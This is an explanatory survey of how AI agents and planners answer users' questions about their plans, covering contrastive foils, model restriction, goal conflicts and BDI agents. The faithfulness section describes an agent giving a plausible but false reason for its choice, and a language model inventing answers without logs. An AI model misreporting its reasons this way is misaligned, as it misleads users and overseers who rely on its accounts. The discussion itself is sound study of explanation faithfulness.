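# Answering user questions about an AI agent's plans and actions

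## What people ask an agent and what an answer can be about

An AI agent is a computer system that observes a situation and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Examples include household robots, game-playing programs, automatic planners and coding agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) defines an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop to fulfil a goal, using tools to access its environment. People who give work to an agent ask what it did while they were away, what it will do next, why it chose one action over another, and what else they could trust it to do.

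*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem of producing good answers back more than four decades to expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written rules. Early expert systems could display the rules behind a conclusion, but a list of rules left out the system's goals and strategy. The problem remains, because a correct answer can still leave out what the person wanted to know.

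### The game of Link and Ganon

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) uses a small game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda* that is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. The hero, Link, shares a grid with a key, a door and a monster, Ganon, who never moves. Link must defeat Ganon and get the key, in either order, and then leave by the door. Walls, the key and the door block Link's path, and Link loses if he steps into Ganon's cell.

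The agent plays Link by pressing keys. W, A, S and D mean up, left, down and right. If Link already faces that way, he takes a step; otherwise he turns without moving. E acts on whatever is in the cell in front of him, by picking up the key, defeating Ganon or opening the door. These keystrokes are the agent's *primitive actions*, the smallest steps it can execute. A coding agent's primitive actions are its tool calls, such as a single shell command.

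A *state* fully describes the situation at one moment, including where everything is, whether Ganon is alive, whether Link has the key, and which way he faces. Verma and colleagues represent the agent as a triple ⟨S, A, T⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of primitive actions, and T: S × A → S is the function that gives the next state for each state and action. The same keystroke in the same state always has the same result.

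One example is a game level that consists of a corridor of seven cells. The key is in cell 1, Link is in cell 3 facing right, Ganon is in cell 6, and the door is cell 7. The keystrokes A A E D D D D E D E win the game. This sequence is a *plan*, a series of actions meant to lead from the current state to a goal. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) also give each action a cost, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. If each keystroke costs 1, this plan costs 10, while fighting Ganon before going back for the key costs 14.

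A *policy* is a rule, π: S → A, that gives an action for every state. If someone moves Link to another cell halfway through, the plan no longer works, but a policy still gives an action for the new state. Either way, playing the game produces a *trajectory*, the record of what the agent observed, wrote and did. Link's trajectory consists of ten keystrokes and the states before and after each one. A language-model agent's trajectory also includes the text it produced.

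Most people would describe the game in terms of getting the key and defeating Ganon rather than as keystrokes such as D D D D. "Defeat Ganon" is a *capability*, a higher-level result that the agent can bring about with its own planning or learning, stated with the conditions under which it can do so. Its *preconditions* are that Ganon is alive and Link is in a neighbouring cell, and its *effects* are that Ganon is gone and his cell is empty. Verma and colleagues' algorithm learned six capabilities for this game: defeating Ganon, going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, picking up the key, and opening the door. Capabilities depend on which agent is playing, so an update to the agent's software can add or remove one even though the game's keys work as before.

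The descriptions use a *user vocabulary*, a set of properties that a person can understand. The vocabulary for this game has seven properties, including "Ganon is alive" and "Link has the key". None of them covers the direction Link faces, so an answer in these terms can't explain why the fourth keystroke, D, only turned Link while the fifth, also D, moved him.

### The questions

Suppose someone stops the game in the corridor after the third keystroke, when Link is in cell 2 and has the key.

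| Kind of question | Example | A true answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do? | "What have you done so far?" | Walked left and picked up the key. |
| What will you do? | "Where are you going next?" | Right, to the cell beside Ganon. |
| Why A? | "Why did you take the key?" | The door does not open without it. |
| Why A rather than B? | "Why get the key first rather than fight Ganon first?" | It takes ten keystrokes, not fourteen. |
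| Why not B? | "Why don't you leave now?" | Ganon is alive and in the way. |
| What if? | "What happens if you just keep pressing D?" | Link walks into cell 6 and loses. |
| How could this be achieved? | "How could you win in nine keystrokes?" | Start Link facing left, which saves a turn. |
| What can you do? | "Can you defeat Ganon from either side?" | Yes, from any neighbouring cell. |

Researchers group these questions differently. Čyras and colleagues treat "what" and "why" as requests for the reasons behind an outcome, and "why not" and "what if" as questions about other outcomes or inputs. They put "how" in its own class, for people who want to know what to change. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, includes "what if" under "how" because both require simulating a change, and ranks "why" as the hardest because it requires undoing what happened and simulating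 something else. These groupings matter less than the fact that only the questions in the first row of the table can be answered from the record alone.

"How" questions can ask what a user would have to give up to reach a goal. They are easy to overlook because people also use "how" to ask how something was done. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. A parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but cooking dinner clashes with the match. If the parent asks "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the answer is that they would have to skip the match. Explaining the existing plan would not answer the question.

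How often people ask each kind of question varies greatly between studies. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. The most common were about details of the task (21.4%), such as "What temperature did you cook the food at?", followed by questions about the robot's abilities (12.6%). "Why" questions made up 9.8%. Participants also rated the importance of the questions on a five-point scale. Questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing, rated highest at 4.01, while "why" questions were second from last at 3.58. The difference is statistically reliable but modest, and no category scored below 3.5.

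*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 15 participants asked 168 questions about plans in three settings, and 157 of them were "why" questions. But the paper also cites a study of people assessing an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft, in which over 70% of the questions were "what" questions.

The results most likely differ because participants started with different knowledge. Krarup and colleagues' participants knew the rules and had watched the plan unfold, while those in the StarCraft study were trying to uncover hidden information. Wachowiak and colleagues' own data support this explanation, since questions about task details made up 36% of the total after a brief written report but only 16% after a video that showed the work. People seem to ask for missing facts first, then for reasons.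 Counting questions also misses whatever people fail to put into words. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users struggled to formulate questions at all, and the few they produced covered a narrow range.

### The foil

A question of the form "why A rather than B?" is a *contrastive question*, and the alternative B is its *foil*. Miller concludes from his survey of philosophy and psychology that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they never mention the alternative. His example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

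In the corridor example, too, "The door does not open without the key" is a good answer for someone who wonders why Link bothered with the key. It doesn't help someone who expected him to fight Ganon first, because Link would have fetched the key either way. That person needs to know that fighting Ganon first takes four extra keystrokes.

Finding the right foil therefore matters as much as finding the right facts. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, suggest that "why did you do A?" often means "I would have done B", at least when the plan is short. When the plan is long, the person may be unable to see which later step A serves. Foils can also be partial. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that "why is this action not in the plan?" compares the plan with every plan that contains the action, and there may be very many of them.

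Identifying the right foil makes the answer shorter. Miller imagines a program that sorts images of insects and spiders. To explain why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the program only needs to mention that the animal has eight legs instead of six. It can leave out the eyes and wings.

Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every "why" question has a foil. They hold that some "why" questions are about a plain fact. A curious person may want the whole chain of causes, with no rival outcome in mind. People ask contrastive questions when something surprises them.

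The counts do not establish how often people who ask "why" have a particular alternative in mind. Krarup and colleagues classify 89.9% of their questions as contrastive, but the largest class, with 75 of the 168, is "why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?" Any "why" question about an action can be read that way. Wachowiak and colleagues counted only contrasts that people spelled out, and found them in 28% of "why" questions. Reading a bare "why" as "why A rather than not A?" does not help much in practice, because answering that question amounts to giving all the causes of A, as Miller notes, following the philosopher Peter Lipton. The person may well have a more specific alternative in mind, but the agent has to guess it or ask.

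### Four things an answer can describe

Two agents that play Link can press exactly the same ten keys in the corridor but choose them in different ways. One searches through possible sequences of keystrokes and picks the shortest that wins. The other follows a fixed rule. It walks towards the key until it has the key, then towards Ganon, then towards the door, and presses E when its current target is in front of it. Verma and colleagues tested both agents that search and agents with hand-coded policies.

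An answer may describe the *record of events*. For example, "Link picked up the key on the third keystroke and defeated Ganon on the eighth" is true of both agents but doesn't explain why either of them did so.

An answer may describe the *problem the agent faced*. "Getting the key first saves four keystrokes" is a fact about the corridor, and would be true even if nobody were playing. Miller uses the term "justification" for an answer that shows why a decision is good, and distinguishes it from an account of how the decision came about.

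That account concerns the *process that chose the action*, which differs between the two agents. The searching agent took the key first because that route was shorter, while the rule-following agent never compared routes.

Finally, an answer may describe the *range of the agent's abilities*. If Ganon is in cell 2, between Link and the key, the searching agent turns left, defeats Ganon and carries on. The rule-following agent also turns left, but it heads for the key, walks into Ganon's cell and loses. A user could not have predicted this loss from the record of the first game or from the sum about keystrokes.

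Chakraborti and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining the planning algorithm, the problem and the plan. They think developers benefit most from explanations of the algorithm, and end users from explanations of the problem. Fox and colleagues agree at least that reciting a planner's internal calculations is the wrong way to answer a layperson, and that "because it got me closer to the goal" is no better, since it states the obvious.

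Even the simplest of these answers depends on a record of the agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who work with coding agents and found that only 20% logged or audited what the agents did. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to such logs may make up a plausible answer unrelated to what the robot did.

### Scope, faithfulness and usefulness

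Three measures make it possible to compare answers as different as these.

An answer's *scope* is the number of situations and questions it covers. An explanation of why Link pressed E on the third keystroke covers one moment in one game, while a description of "defeat Ganon" applies to every level where its preconditions hold. Researchers call narrow answers local and broad ones global. The scope people need can change over time. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users first asked global questions to check the model behind the plans, then local questions about particular actions once they trusted the model.

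*Faithfulness* is how well an answer matches what the agent did, what it can do, or why it acted. For language-processing models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose the rule-following agent says, "I got the key first because it saves four keystrokes." This answer is unfaithful because the saving played no part in the choice, but it is plausible because the reason is sensible and a user can check that the saving is real. A user who believes it will assume that the agent compares routes and will trust it in the second corridor, where Link will walk into the monster. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a model's prediction of whether an offender will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.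 They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

*Usefulness* is how much an answer improves the user's predictions, decisions or warranted trust, meaning trust that the agent's actual performance justifies. An answer can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights go with correct outputs, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. Conversely, a complete printout of the searching agent's calculations would be perfectly faithful but useless to most people who play the game.

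Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems faithful can only measure its plausibility, because people who could see how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simpler than the process it describes leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find a case where the two diverge. They would rather know how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its purpose.

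## Explaining actions from the planner's own model

A planner searches for a plan using an explicit model, which lists the starting state, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and usually costs. If an agent chose its actions this way, there is a strong case for computing its answers from the same model. The model already contains the facts that make the plan work, so nobody has to guess them afterwards, and anyone who has the model can check the answers. The planner can also use the model to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a record of events doesn't contain.

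### SHRDLU

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd built at MIT around 1970, gave answers of this kind. A user typed commands in English, and a simulated arm moved blocks on a table. SHRDLU broke each command into goals and subgoals. For example, to put a red cube on a green one, it first had to clear the top of the red cube by moving whatever stood there.

The program kept a list of its past actions and the goal each one served. If a user asked why it had moved a pyramid, it looked up the goal one level higher and replied that it did so to clear off the red cube. If the user asked why again, it gave the next goal up, which was to put the red cube on the green one. When the questions reached the user's own command, the program answered "because you asked me to".

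These answers were faithful, because the goals on the list were the ones that had produced the actions. But the list held only goals that SHRDLU had pursued, so it didn't help users who wanted to know why SHRDLU hadn't put the pyramid somewhere else.

### Causal links

A program can give similar answers from a finished plan even if the planner kept no record of its goals. Action A has a *causal link* to a later action B if A makes one of B's preconditions true and nothing in between makes it false again. To answer "why A?", the program follows the links forward from A until they reach part of the goal.

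In the corridor game, the third keystroke picks up the key that Link needs to open the door with the tenth. If the planner's model includes the direction Link faces, the planner can also explain that the fourth keystroke turns him right because the fifth moves him right only if he already faces that way.

*Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) justifies an action with a short argument: the agent should take the action because its preconditions hold now and it leads to a state where a goal holds. In the paper's example, a tower of four blocks, A on B on C on D, has to become two towers, C on A and D on B. The argument for taking A off B is that A is then on the table, as the goal requires. The move also clears B, which lets the agent take B off C next. The argument misses this second reason because it only considers the state right after the action, and in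 long plans many actions matter only for what they make possible later.

Some causal links are too obvious to help. Fox and colleagues discuss a plan for two planetary rovers and ask why Rover 0 took a rock sample. "So that it can transmit the data later" is true, but the plan has only twelve steps and anyone can see the transmission among them. Links are more informative when cause and effect lie far apart. In a plan for an electricity network, the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when the load would be too heavy to reconfigure the network.

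Someone who asks about the rock sample probably wants to know why the other rover didn't take it. Causal links can't explain that, since they only connect actions in the plan.

### Turning a question into a constraint

Fox and colleagues proposed forcing the user's alternative on the planner and letting it plan again. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, and later Krarup and colleagues developed the proposal into working software. The method, which Krarup and colleagues call model restriction, has six steps:

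1. The user asks a question about the plan, such as "why is action A not in it?"
2. The software turns the foil into a constraint and adds it to the model.
3. The same planner solves the restricted problem.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The user sees both plans side by side, with the added and removed actions marked and the difference in cost.
6. The user accepts a plan or asks another question about either one.

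The restricted problem Π × φ adds the constraint φ to the original planning problem Π. By definition, every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ, so the alternative is always something the agent could have done under the original model. Cashmore and colleagues consider the check in step 4 essential in safety-critical work such as oil drilling, where users trust only the model they have verified.

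The planner needs no changes, because the constraint consists of extra facts in the model. To force A into the plan, the software adds the fact "A has been done", makes it an effect of A, and includes it in the goal. To keep A out, it adds the fact "A has not been done", which is true at the start, must still be true at the end, and becomes false if A happens. To confine A to a time window, it gives A a precondition that is true only during the window.

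Krarup and colleagues wrote constraints for seven forms of question. The table's last column shows how many of the 168 questions in their first study took each form.

| Question | Constraint | Times asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why is A not in the plan? | A must happen. | 17 |
| Why is A in the plan? | A must not happen. | 75 |
| Why A at this point rather than B? | Keep the plan up to this point, do B, then plan onwards. | 35 |
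| Why A before B rather than after? | A may happen only after B. | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside this time window? | A may happen only inside the window. | 6 |
| Why does A not happen inside this time window? | A must happen inside the window and may also happen at other times. | 2 |
| Why A at this time rather than earlier (or later)? | A must happen, and only before (or after) a new time. | 6 |

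Users can combine constraints. For example, they can replace action A with action B anywhere in the plan by forbidding A and requiring B. They could also dictate a whole plan one action at a time, so they can reach any valid plan through some series of questions.

### Two robots in a warehouse

The main example in Krarup and colleagues' paper is a small warehouse. Six shelves stand in a ring, and two robots, Tom and Jerry, drive between neighbouring shelves. Tom starts at shelf 5, and Jerry starts at shelf 3 with pallet 1. Pallet 1 has to go to shelf 6, and pallet 2 has to go from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and it can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. Each shelf has room for one robot. A plan is better if it takes fewer minutes.

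In the original plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then drives on to shelf 2. Jerry takes pallet 1 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there, and delivers it to shelf 1. The plan takes 20.003 minutes. The extra 0.003 minutes is there because the planner leaves a tiny gap between actions that depend on each other.

Tom passes pallet 2 without picking it up, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. If Tom must load it, the planner has Tom set up both shelves, come back for the pallet and deliver it. Jerry waits at shelf 5 until shelf 6 is free. This plan takes 23.502 minutes, so the answer is that having Tom load the pallet adds three and a half minutes.

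Tom's trip to shelf 2 moves him away from shelf 1, where Jerry needs to unload. This trip also looks pointless, since both shelves are ready by then. If the user forbids it, the planner returns the same 23.502-minute plan.

A user might also ask why Jerry unloads pallet 1 before pallet 2. Reversing the order gives a 27.503-minute plan in which Jerry delivers pallet 2 and Tom goes to shelf 3 to fetch pallet 1. The constraint only stops Jerry from unloading pallet 1 first, so the planner could give that pallet to Tom.

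Sometimes no plan satisfies the foil. Suppose the user asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 on arrival instead of loading pallet 2. If Tom loaded the pallet first, both robots would be carrying pallets with no shelf ready, and neither could set one up, so they could never unload. This answer is more informative than a difference in plan cost because it shows the user exactly what goes wrong.

### Getting the intended foil

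A planner may satisfy a constraint in a way the user did not intend. In Cashmore and colleagues' version of the warehouse, the user asks why Tom leaves shelf 6 without the pallet. In the new plan, Tom loads the pallet, immediately puts it back, and carries on as before, three and a half minutes late. The user then has to ask whether Tom should have taken the pallet to its destination.

Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner to return to the state where the user's action was inserted, though it may still get back there a few steps later. Krarup and colleagues tried requiring the user's action to contribute to a goal through an unbroken chain of effects. Their test question was why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, which neither delivery needs. Without the requirement, Tom sets up the shelf for no purpose and the plan takes 23.004 minutes. With it, Tom meets the requirement through a pointless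 detour, putting pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and picking it up again before delivering it, and the plan takes 29.003 minutes.

The answer also depends on where replanning starts. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes a depot with two trucks, two drivers and two packages for different destinations. The plan uses both trucks and finishes at time 62. A user who wants to keep one truck in reserve asks why package 1 doesn't go into truck 1 with package 2.

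Replanning from the beginning just swaps the packages between the trucks and finishes at 62 again. Replanning from the moment after the user's action uses one truck and finishes at 104, which is what the user wanted to know, but it keeps everything planned before that action. In a variant where one driver has to walk for 60 time units to reach the depot, the new plan still includes the walk, although one driver is now enough, and finishes at 186. Planning the parts before and after the user's action separately removes the walk and brings the time back to 104. A user who saw only the 186 would greatly overestimate how much time keeping a truck in reserve adds.

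A comparison may not reveal the reason for an action, even with the right foil. When Fox and colleagues stop Rover 0 from taking the rock sample, Rover 1 does everything and the mission takes 63.006 time units instead of 53.003. The user then asks why Rover 1 does everything. The planner adds a useless drive if it has to use Rover 0 in some way, and it finds no plan if Rover 0 has to achieve a goal other than the rock sample.

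The rock sample is the only job Rover 0 can do, because it can't reach the soil that the mission has to sample and only Rover 1 has a camera that can take the required picture. Giving the user these two facts from the model would have explained this directly. Comparisons therefore work better when shown with causal links, and Cashmore and colleagues suggest drawing both plans as one graph of links with the differences in colour.

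### Goals that conflict

People often want more than any plan can achieve, and then ask why the plan leaves something out. Fouilhé and colleagues answer such questions by working out which goals conflict.

Let G be the set of goals the user wants to achieve. A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a set of goals C ⊆ G that no plan can achieve together, although each smaller subset of C has a plan that achieves it. A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals R ⊆ G that the user could give up to make the rest achievable together, but giving up only part of R would not be enough.

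In the family afternoon, with the goals of shopping (S), cooking dinner (C) and the match (M), the only minimal unsolvable subset is {C, M}. There are two minimal correction sets, {C} and {M}, because giving up either goal resolves the conflict.

A *hitting set* contains at least one goal from every conflict, and it is minimal if removing any goal would stop it from being a hitting set. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, because a set of goals is achievable exactly when it contains no conflict. The user therefore has to give up at least one goal from each conflict, and doing so is enough.

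Suppose that shopping clashed with cooking too, so that the conflicts were {C, M} and {C, S}. The minimal correction sets would then be {C} and {M, S}, so the parent could give up either cooking or both of the other activities.

In this version of the afternoon, "why not?" and "how?" have different answers. Suppose the current plan includes the match and shopping but not dinner. To explain why dinner is missing, the system finds every conflict made up of dinner and goals that the plan achieves, then removes dinner from each. This gives {M} and {S}, so either activity alone rules out dinner. To explain how the parent could cook dinner, the system looks for corrections that keep dinner and finds {M, S}, so both other activities have to go. If there are no such conflicts, the parent can add dinner without giving up either activity. If dinner forms a conflict by itself, no plan can include it.

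The number of conflicts and corrections can grow exponentially with the number of goals. An example afternoon with 19 activities has 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, so a system has to select which ones to show or summarise them.

### Language models as translators

Krarup and colleagues' software makes users choose a question from a list and fill in the details. Fouilhé and colleagues let people type questions in their own words. Their system surrounds a planner with four components that all use the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini:

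- The question suggester offers one to three questions that suit the current plan.
- The question translator identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns. "Do I have the time to buy shoes" becomes a "can" question about shopping.
- The goal translator turns new wishes into logical formulas. "Never bring kids shopping" becomes □¬at(kid, store), which means that at every moment the child is not at the store.
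- The explanation translator turns the computed conflicts and corrections into a reply, and handles follow-up questions.

A planner and a separate algorithm compute the plans, conflicts and corrections. The system also gives users its interpretation of their question before it answers, so they can check for a mistranslation.

Fouilhé and colleagues divide the work this way because they think language models cannot reliably do complex planning alone. That argument weakens as models improve. A better argument is that the algorithm establishes that no plan achieves the conflicting goals together, whereas a language model could generate a fluent description of the same conflict without checking that it exists.

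This guarantee doesn't cover the translation. Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 questions by hand and found that the question translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Some of the errors sent questions to the explanation translator without first running the conflict-finding algorithm, so the answers could be invented. The researchers didn't measure whether the written summaries were correct. The goal translator is also untested, because they switched it off for their user study.

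### What a costlier alternative proves

The quality of the warehouse answers is limited by the planner's ability to find the best plan. Let c*(Π) be the lowest cost of any plan for Π. A constraint can rule plans out but never adds any, so c*(Π × φ) ≥ c*(Π). If the planner always finds an optimal plan, the difference between these two costs is exactly how much the foil adds to the cost. But Borgo and colleagues point out that planners can't be expected to find optimal plans in many real settings, where problems involve time and numerical quantities. The alternative may then look worse only because the planner found a poor plan for the restricted problem.

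Krarup and colleagues' experiments show that this concern is real. They generated 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems. On the harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans than the original. In the most extreme case, a constraint shortened a plan of length 256 by 85. Another constraint added 2,541 to a plan of length 2,880, and the comparison can't show how much of that increase the foil made necessary. In 86 cases, the planner ran out of time without finding a plan or proving that none existed.

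If the alternative scores better on the planner's objective, the original plan was not the best, because the alternative is valid under the same model. If it scores worse, the user learns only that the planner found no better alternative in the time available. If the planner runs out of time before finding any alternative, the user learns even less.

One reply is that finding a better plan is a benefit. Borgo and colleagues and Krarup and colleagues both want users' questions to improve plans as well as explain them, and an expert who suspects a flaw may well be right. This is a good defence of model restriction as a planning tool but a weaker defence of it as explanation, because a user who hears that the alternative takes longer will probably assume that it necessarily does.

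More careful wording would help. Fox and colleagues phrase one of their rover answers as "I cannot find a plan", which is no stronger than what the planner has shown. A planner could also compute a lower bound on the cost of any plan for the restricted problem. If that bound exceeds the original plan's cost, the foil is certainly worse.

Goal-conflict answers avoid comparing plan costs, but establishing each conflict requires proving that no plan can achieve those goals together, which can be slow or impossible. Krarup and colleagues note that planning with numeric variables is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. The larger afternoon-planning problem in Fouilhé and colleagues' study has only eleven time levels, but they still computed all the conflicts in advance so that participants wouldn't have to wait.

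### The problem or the search

Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot directly answer questions about the planning process. If the warehouse planner had stopped at the first plan it found, using Tom would still take three and a half minutes longer, but the planner would never have compared the two plans. An answer citing the extra time would justify the choice without describing how the planner made it.

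Fox and colleagues reply that a planner's internal calculations mean little to a layperson anyway. Borgo and colleagues add that a plan is justified by evidence that it is at least as good as the one the user would have chosen.

This reply is convincing for someone who only has to approve or reject a plan. The objection also barely applies to an optimal planner, which returns a plan only if no other plan has a lower cost, so the difference in cost is the reason for the choice. With other planners, it may not be the reason, which matters to anyone who wants to predict how the agent will handle its next job and to an engineer who needs to find out why it failed to find a better plan.

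### Wrong and missing models

Cashmore and colleagues assume that the model is correct and free of uncertainty. The check in step 4 can't test this assumption, because it uses the same model. If the model contains the wrong driving time between shelves 6 and 1, the plan, the alternative and the difference in cost may all be wrong.

If the planner's model contains a wrong driving time, an explanation based on that model is still faithful, because the agent relied on that time. An explicit model also makes the mistake easier to find. A warehouse worker who sees that the model allows four minutes for a ten-minute drive can point to the number that needs changing. If the user's understanding is wrong instead, comparing plans won't identify the mistake, and the system has to compare the user's model with the agent's.

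A model can also help explain why a plan has stopped working. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission. Its software kept a list of the fixed facts the plan depended on, such as which waypoints had a clear route between them. At time 215, the vehicle found that two of the waypoints had no clear route between them after all. The plan didn't use that route until time 401, but the software could already report which action had become impossible and which fact had changed.

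These explanations require an agent that chooses its actions by reasoning over an explicit model, which many agents don't do. The rule-following agent that plays Link never uses one. Coding agents usually work without a complete list of the preconditions and effects of their shell commands. An engineer could write a model for such an agent afterwards and use the same computations to get correct answers about the task, but those answers would match the agent's own reasons only by coincidence.

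## Explaining by the agent's reasons or by the user's misunderstanding

A planner that compares costs gives the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. Two other approaches fit the answer to the person. One explains an agent's actions by its goals and beliefs, as people explain each other's actions. The other identifies and corrects the person's misunderstanding of the agent.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

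Explaining by reasons draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle's book *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004). *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) takes from it the idea that people explain their choices by citing their beliefs, desires and *valuings*, which are preferences for one thing over another. For example, someone might say they took an umbrella because they thought it would rain, wanted to stay dry, and preferred umbrellas to raincoats.

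Some agents store the same kinds of information. A *belief-desire-intention agent*, or BDI agent, follows a theory of human planning that the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it actually pursues. In the program these are ordinary data, with beliefs stored as database entries and intentions as plans the agent has committed to. Programmers write the plans in advance and specify when each can be used, so the agent chooses among them instead of searching for a new one.

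As with SHRDLU's list of goals, the beliefs and goals in an answer can be the ones that the program used when it chose. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes an early system by Maaike Harbers and colleagues that kept a log of the agent's past beliefs, goals and actions and selected reasons from it on request. It selected them by fixed patterns. Winikoff, Sidorenko and two co-authors published a general algorithm in 2021, in *Why Bad Coffee?*

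### Why did you get your own card?

The algorithm works on a *goal-plan tree*, which shows how the agent can break each goal down into smaller goals and actions. In the 2021 paper's example, an office agent has the goal of getting coffee and three ways to do so:

- **Kitchen coffee** is free but poor. The agent must get a staff card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, and get the coffee.
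- **Office coffee** is free and decent, but a colleague called Ann must be in her office.
- **Shop coffee** is good but expensive, and the agent needs money.

Some goals in the tree require the agent to do everything below them, as kitchen coffee does. Others, such as "get coffee" and "get a staff card", require it to choose one option. To answer "why did you do X?", the algorithm collects three kinds of reason:

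1. **Desires** are the goals above X in the tree. The algorithm skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
2. **Beliefs** are the conditions that made X possible, including the preconditions of earlier actions, and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. The algorithm leaves out any precondition that an earlier step was bound to bring about.
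3. **Valuings** come from the choices above X. If another option was available and the agent didn't take it, the algorithm adds that the agent preferred the one it took.

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It has money and could have borrowed a card, but Ann is out. If someone asks why it got its own card, the answer contains six reasons: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, it had its own card, Ann wasn't in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

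The two preferences are the weakest part of this answer. The algorithm infers them from the choice itself, so "I preferred kitchen coffee" may add nothing to the fact that the agent went to the kitchen. It is also misleading if the program simply took the first plan on its list. Winikoff notes that programmers can record in the tree how each option affects what the agent values, such as price and quality, so that the answer can explain the preference. The tree can also mark a choice as ordered, meaning that the agent takes the first option whose conditions hold. The algorithm then reports only why the earlier options were unavailable.

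### Why your own card rather than a colleague's?

Winikoff's 2026 extension treats the foil as a filter. To answer "why X instead of F?", the algorithm starts from the reasons for X and removes those that have no bearing on the difference. If anc(N, X) means that goal N lies above action X in the tree, the goals that still matter are those for which

anc(N, X) ∧ ¬anc(N, F).

The algorithm keeps these goals, their conditions, and the preconditions of X. It also keeps failed conditions and preferences from any choice among these goals, and from the lowest goal above both X and F, because the two courses of action separate there. It drops the preconditions of earlier actions because, Winikoff argues, someone who asks about X has probably accepted everything before it, or they would have asked about an earlier action.

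If a user asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of the six reasons are relevant: it had its own card, and it preferred that one. Both actions serve the goal of getting kitchen coffee, so the reasons above the choice of card don't explain why the agent chose one over the other.

How many reasons the definition removes depends on where the two actions separate. If the user asks why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, it removes none, not even Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the shop. A bare "why?" also returns all six reasons here, because when the user names no foil, the algorithm combines the answers for every action that could have replaced X.

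Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive answers typically are by generating 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and comparing full and contrastive answers for each action and each possible foil. When full answers had more than ten reasons, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length, so the difference grew as full answers got longer. We can't tell from random trees how long real agents' answers are, but contrastive answers were also much shorter for two trees from a competition for BDI agents (an elevator controller and a logistics program).

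A short answer can omit the main reason if it addresses a contrast the user didn't have in mind. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a rescue drone has agreed to guide a first responder but flies towards a charging station. The full answer includes the drone's low battery. The contrastive answer is only that the drone flew to the station instead of charging at once because it wasn't there yet. A user who expected the drone to guide the responder needs to know about the battery, and participants in Winikoff's user study preferred the full answer in this case.

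### The event that ruled out the alternative

A condition such as "there was no beer in the fridge" may explain a choice without explaining when or how the agent found out. In 2026, Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, added this information from the agent's execution trace, a log of its changes of belief, choices of plan and actions. Their method handles agents written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language. Each AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a set of conditions, and a list of steps. If Pre(π) is the trigger and conditions of plan π, Ex-Plan works as follows:

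1. It finds π_R, the plan that produced the action in question.
2. It finds the plans that contain the foil as a step and selects π_F, the one whose preconditions are most similar to those of π_R.
3. It computes Δ = Pre(π_F) \ Pre(π_R), the preconditions that the foil's plan has and the actual plan lacks.
4. For each condition in Δ, it searches the trace backwards from the moment the agent selected π_R, looking for the last event that made the condition false.

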